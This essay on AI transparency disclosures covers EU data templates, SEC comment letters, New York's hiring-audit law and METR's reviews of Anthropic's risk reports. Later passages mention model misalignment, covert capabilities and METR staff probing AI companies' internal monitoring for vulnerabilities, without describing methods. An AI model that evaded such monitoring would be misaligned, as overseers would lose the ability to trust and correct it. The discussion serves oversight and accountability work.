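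Companies can also comply without informing anyone by over-reporting. When an American law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, since a producer is less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. The statement "may include copyrighted material" protects an AI developer in the same way.

The grades for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 summary suggest that better questions don't produce specific answers when those answers could expose a company to lawsuits. The AI Accountability Lab gave the summary 93% for transparency on synthetic and other data, where OpenAI named its own older models, but 50% on public datasets. The template calls for names in both places, but naming a dataset, unlike naming an old model, could help someone sue OpenAI.

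### What specific disclosure costs

Some details would help attackers if published. For example, someone who wanted to slip illegal images into training data could use a developer's list of filtered keywords. The EU template calls for a general description of such filters without the details. If the sensitive detail is a number, such as a benefits agency's fraud threshold, the public form could give a range and the date of the last test, while an official holds the exact figure.

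Protecting trade secrets requires a similar compromise. The European Commission asks for the least detail about licensed data, because the rights holders already know what they sold, and more about public datasets. xAI's objection that disclosure helps competitors is weaker if developers all rely on "essentially the same underlying corpus of publicly available data", as Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues. This argument seems right for the most common websites but not for the proportions in which a developer mixes its data, which the template explicitly leaves out.

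The burden on small organisations looks manageable. The EU lets small companies list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. Small developers with open projects have earned the best grades in the AI Accountability Lab's table. The Swiss model Apertus got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while OpenAI's models got C+ and D+. The comparison somewhat favours the small developers, because some of them use only licensed or public data and so have less to explain, and because the grading method deducts points for optional fields that a company may lawfully leave empty. Still, their summaries show that a developer doesn't need a large legal department to complete the form. When public bodies share a system, the agency that runs it could fill in the technical fields once for all of them.

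Templates also become outdated. About a year after the form came out, its 10-trillion-token limit already fails to distinguish between OpenAI's models. The Commission can revise its template without new legislation, whereas changing AB 2013's list of subjects would require amending the statute. But each revision makes it hard to compare answers over time, because nobody can tell whether a different answer reflects a real change or only the new question. Asking the old and new questions together for one year would let researchers link the two sets of answers. A small core of questions, such as how many people a system affected, should stay the same for as long as possible.

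### A question rewritten

Suppose the invented benefits agency is told to "Describe how your organisation ensures appropriate human oversight of AI." It can produce boilerplate just by restating the question: "We ensure appropriate human oversight of all our AI." The rewritten item applies to one system at a time.

| Part of the item | Wording | The agency's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Name the system and the decision it affects. | Housing fraud model, used in decisions to stop payment |
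| Definition | Count a review only if the reviewer saw the case file and could overrule the system before the decision took effect. | None needed |
| Numbers | In 2026, how many cases did the system flag, how many did staff review, and in how many did they overrule it? | 6,000 flagged, 5,400 reviewed, 810 overruled |
| Missing figures | If you give no figure, choose "not measured" and say when you will start, or "withheld" and say why and which official has it. | Does not apply |
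| Change | Give last year's figures. If the share reviewed changed by more than five percentage points, say why. | 6,000 flagged, 5,900 reviewed, 700 overruled. The Leeds office lost two caseworkers in March. |

The agency's share of reviewed cases fell from 98% to 90%, so it has to explain the drop. An auditor can compare the 5,400 reviews with the case files, and a legislator can ask what happened to the other 600 claimants. The agency could still count a ten-second glance at the file as a review, but then the number of overruled cases would probably fall, and the fall would appear on next year's form.

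## Do outside checks keep disclosures informative?

The hypothetical benefits agency will probably answer a question that calls for a number, but it has more reason to answer truthfully if someone may check. Checks differ in how much the checker sees and what consequences the discloser faces after a bad result. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What the checker sees | What a poor disclosure can lead to |
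|---|---|---|
| Public score | The published text | Embarrassment |
| Regulator's question | The published text, then the organisation's reply | A published exchange and a revised text |
| Confidential report | A fuller text that only officials receive | Whatever the officials choose to do |
| Third-party audit | The data or records that the rule specifies | A bad result that the organisation has to publish |
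| Evaluator with inside access | Internal documents, tools and staff | A critical report by someone who has seen the evidence |
| Penalty | Whatever an investigation turns up | A fine or a lawsuit |

Public scores are cheap to produce, but an organisation can satisfy a scorer who sees only the text just by improving the text. There is little evidence that scores change what organisations write. After Mallesons found no specific use of AI in the Digital Transformation Agency's statement, the agency added one. But the agency had also revised its standard in the meantime, so the criticism may not have prompted the addition.

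### Questions from a regulator

When SEC staff find a company's filing unclear or incomplete, they can send the company a *comment letter* asking questions or requesting changes. The SEC later publishes the letter and the company's reply, so other companies can see what the staff object to.

Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, tested whether companies learn from SEC comment letters sent to other companies. They studied companies that had received no letter, and used cosine similarity to measure how much each one changed its risk section the following year. Changes were larger if the SEC had questioned the risk section of the industry leader, a close rival or many others in the same industry.

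The changes seem to have made the disclosures more informative. After a letter to the industry leader, the other companies wrote more text specific to themselves, which made them less likely to receive a letter about their own risk sections. The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it doesn't show how much useful text a typical company added.

Brown and colleagues measured company-specific text by removing much of the wording that is general or common to the industry and counting what remained. That count can include unusual phrases that state no facts, as the museum's rewritten statement might. Researchers must also rule out the possibility that a new danger to an industry attracted the SEC's attention and would have led every company to rewrite its risk section anyway.

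Still, the evidence that regulators' questions work is stronger than the evidence that their speeches do. The SEC's public warnings about AI boilerplate in 2024 had no obvious effect, but a speech doesn't identify which of a company's sentences are inadequate. Researchers could repeat the test with the dozens of comments on AI that SEC staff have sent since 2021, by checking whether disclosures by the recipients' rivals became more specific. If they did, a regulator with few staff could publicly question one prominent company and let the others learn from it.

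Companies can also learn to avoid questions, since the SEC is less likely to query the industry's standard wording. For *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, researchers spoke to a director at one of the four largest accounting firms, which keeps a database of companies' risk disclosures and the SEC's comments on them. The firm can use it to estimate a client's chance of getting a letter from the SEC. The two findings are compatible, since a company can keep the standard passages and add a few facts of its own, although it is easier to copy wording that has already passed review.

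Reviewers' attention is limited too. Mayew (2020) examined letters in which the SEC asked companies about their dealings with countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. These letters were less likely to raise accounting issues, and the SEC was more likely to have missed an error in the company's accounts. Questions about other risks did not have this effect, so asking about AI need not crowd out other work. A regulator that adds a politically important subject to its reviews should still expect some other part of them to become less thorough.

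### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a third-party *bias audit* of certain automated tools that employers use to hire or promote people. The audit must be from within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of it on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's *impact ratio* is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

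*Null Compliance* (2024) looked at 391 employers in the law's first months and found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These low numbers are hard to interpret because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough to fall under the law. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, uses no such tool, or has concluded that its tool isn't covered.

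A longer search produced a similar result. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had a report. More than 98% of those companies use software to track job applicants, according to an industry report the paper cites, though the law may not cover much of that software.

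The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit found that the city's consumer and worker protection department had handled complaints badly and reviewed employers' compliance inaccurately. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a vendor of compliance templates, reports that the state's auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the department had found one. If the auditors were right about all 17, an employer that broke the law was unlikely to be caught even when the department checked its website.

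Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists the city department's limited proactive enforcement among the audit's findings. Relying on complaints is a particularly poor way to enforce a disclosure law, because a candidate who never received a notice doesn't know there is anything to complain about. The department has agreed to adopt most of the state comptroller's recommendations. Repeating the search of the same 391 employers would show whether that has led to more bias audits.

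In 2026 a further state audit examined how the city government manages its own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported that the city relies on its agencies to say which tools they use. A spokesman for the city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools, but as with the Dutch register, a growing list doesn't show how many tools are missing.

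### When the audit becomes a formality

An audit can also satisfy Local Law 144 without showing whether a hiring tool is biased. The published audits contain many numbers, so they would score well on any measure of specificity. But Gerchick and colleagues found that many audits left out applicants whose sex or race the employer did not know, and that these omissions could often hide an impact ratio below 0.8.

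In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, it would have advanced 40 of 120 women and the true ratio would be 0.67, but the audit would still report 0.8.

Other problems are harder to see from the published numbers. Some audits used test data instead of records of real applicants, and some combined data that readers could not then separate. Researchers have also warned that an auditor could try several datasets and report the one with the best result. Employers and auditors often overwrote the old audit when they posted a new one. One report disappeared before Gerchick's team could verify its data.

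Auditors in New York measure results, unlike the auditors Michael Power criticised, but only the results the law names. An auditor can meet every legal requirement without checking whether recruiters ignore the tool's scores, or whether the tool disadvantages disabled applicants, whom the required statistics don't cover.

### The California Report's answer

Critics use the term *transparency washing* for disclosure that makes an organisation look open without revealing much. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "trust but verify" approach to guard against it. Governor Newsom had convened experts to produce the report after vetoing SB 1047, and its approach later shaped SB 53.

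In this approach, policymakers set clear standards for disclosure and then make sure that other people can contradict what the companies publish. Bommasani and colleagues recommend third-party evaluation with legal protection for the evaluators, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release.

Evaluators, employees and incident reports are useful together because they reveal different failures. An evaluator can find that a safeguard doesn't work, while an employee may know that the company recently switched it off. Incident reports can reveal a danger that neither of them thought to look for. A company that expects scrutiny from all three has less to gain from a flattering account, and its disclosures are not checked only by an auditor working through a checklist.

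The report sets out principles without endorsing any particular bill. SB 53 put some of them into law but lets developers decide whether to use outside assessors, so most recent progress on outside evaluation has come from voluntary agreements.

### Two versions of one risk report

Anthropic's agreement with METR allows an unusually direct comparison between a published self-report and a fuller one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a redacted public version and an internal version. The public version is 186 pages and far from boilerplate. It divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims and states how confident the company is in them. One claim is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities".

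Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' still limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards and training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

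The reviewers also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, because they had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from that version. None of the measures researchers use to study disclosures would have detected this problem, because the published text was specific. Only someone who had read both versions could know that the missing examples made the monitoring look weaker.

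Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they were checking one self-report against a longer one. METR has tested the monitoring itself on other occasions. METR's *Updates* record that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI that autumn, with similar results. This kind of work is the best reply to the objection that auditors test only procedure.

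METR's reviews also seem to affect what Anthropic publishes. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated less than three weeks apart, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text to match the second. In May it again wrote an original and an updated review, this time of a section on AI that automates research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the updated review anticipated.

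*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, reports that by August Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. More capable models could explain the higher rating without any influence from METR. But an organisation drifting toward boilerplate would be unlikely to disclose a mistake that nobody outside it knew about.

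### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. The company announced different terms on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that Anthropic had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, because the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information would help attackers, and some is commercially sensitive.

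Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can still require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and less freedom to publish.

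OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Losing the veto did not mean that readers saw more of the evidence, as three of METR's assessments show.

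| METR's assessment | The company's power over the text | What it redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Redaction | Nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted it |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's report, 20 October | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| How far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, 5 November | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

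The first row is based on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and the third on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive internal data. When evaluators see more confidential information, their reports contain more to redact. Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead.

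The redactions are less damaging because METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could also disagree with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

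Before the October announcement, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such an arrangement could not work because METR is too small and too close to the industry, and because Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that hosts some of them. SE Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties.

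The new terms resolve only part of this. METR can now publish criticism that Anthropic dislikes, and its public disagreement over the threshold suggests that it will. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, which should help with staffing. But although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from the inside, Anthropic, unlike a bank, can ask its evaluators to leave.

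Independent experts are also hard to find because the field is small, and governments and companies are recruiting from the same few people. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and helped write the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic. Another of that report's writers now works at the California office that receives developers' incident reports. Neither move is improper.

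### Public reports or fuller confidential ones

A developer can tell an official or an embedded evaluator things it can't safely make public. This is the main argument for confidential reports, such as the summaries of internal risk that SB 53 sends to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the public version were the only one, lawyers and security staff would remove the sensitive details and nobody outside the company would see them.

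Confidential reports have fewer readers than public ones, and it is harder to know whether those readers check them properly. New York's auditors could expose the city's poor enforcement of Local Law 144 because they could look at the same employers' websites and compare their results with the city's. If employers had sent their audits privately to the city, only someone with access to its files could have discovered what it missed. Researchers, rivals and journalists can't correct a confidential report because they never see it, and it can decay into boilerplate as easily as a public one if officials file it unread.

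The August report suggests a way to combine the two. The developer writes a full version and a public one, and an outside reader of both states whether the omissions make the public version misleading, without having to reveal what was omitted. Without publishing the withheld examples, METR told the public that the monitoring was weaker than it looked.

For this to work, the reader needs a guaranteed right to make that statement, and the developer shouldn't be able to choose a more agreeable reader the following year. The reader should answer the same questions each time, so that later readers can tell whether the gap between the versions is growing. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of Anthropic's announcement that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A developer could also publish most of the redacted evidence after a year or two, so that readers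 could judge whether the redactions had been justified.

### What penalties reward

Penalties strengthen the other checks, but they also push companies harder toward whatever standard the judge or regulator applies. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* draws on more than 500 American court opinions from 1996 to 2015 on whether companies had warned investors well enough to earn legal protection for their forecasts. When judges found a warning inadequate, their most common reason was that the company had left out an important risk, and the natural response to such rulings is to list more risks.

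Some judges rewarded companies for disclosures that were long or copied. One was impressed that Motorola's risk factors extended "beyond eight pages". Another court accepted a company's warning because it was "virtually identical" to language that a higher court had already approved. A ruling like that gives careful lawyers a strong reason to reuse approved language instead of writing their own.

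A penalty is more likely to produce information if it applies to leaving out a specific fact. A company can satisfy a judge by adding more warnings, but if it must report how many claims its staff reviewed, extra text can't replace the number. The same principle could close the largest gap in Local Law 144. If an employer had to publish a signed statement of why its hiring tool falls outside the law, failing to publish one would be a violation that anyone could see, and a false reason could be investigated.
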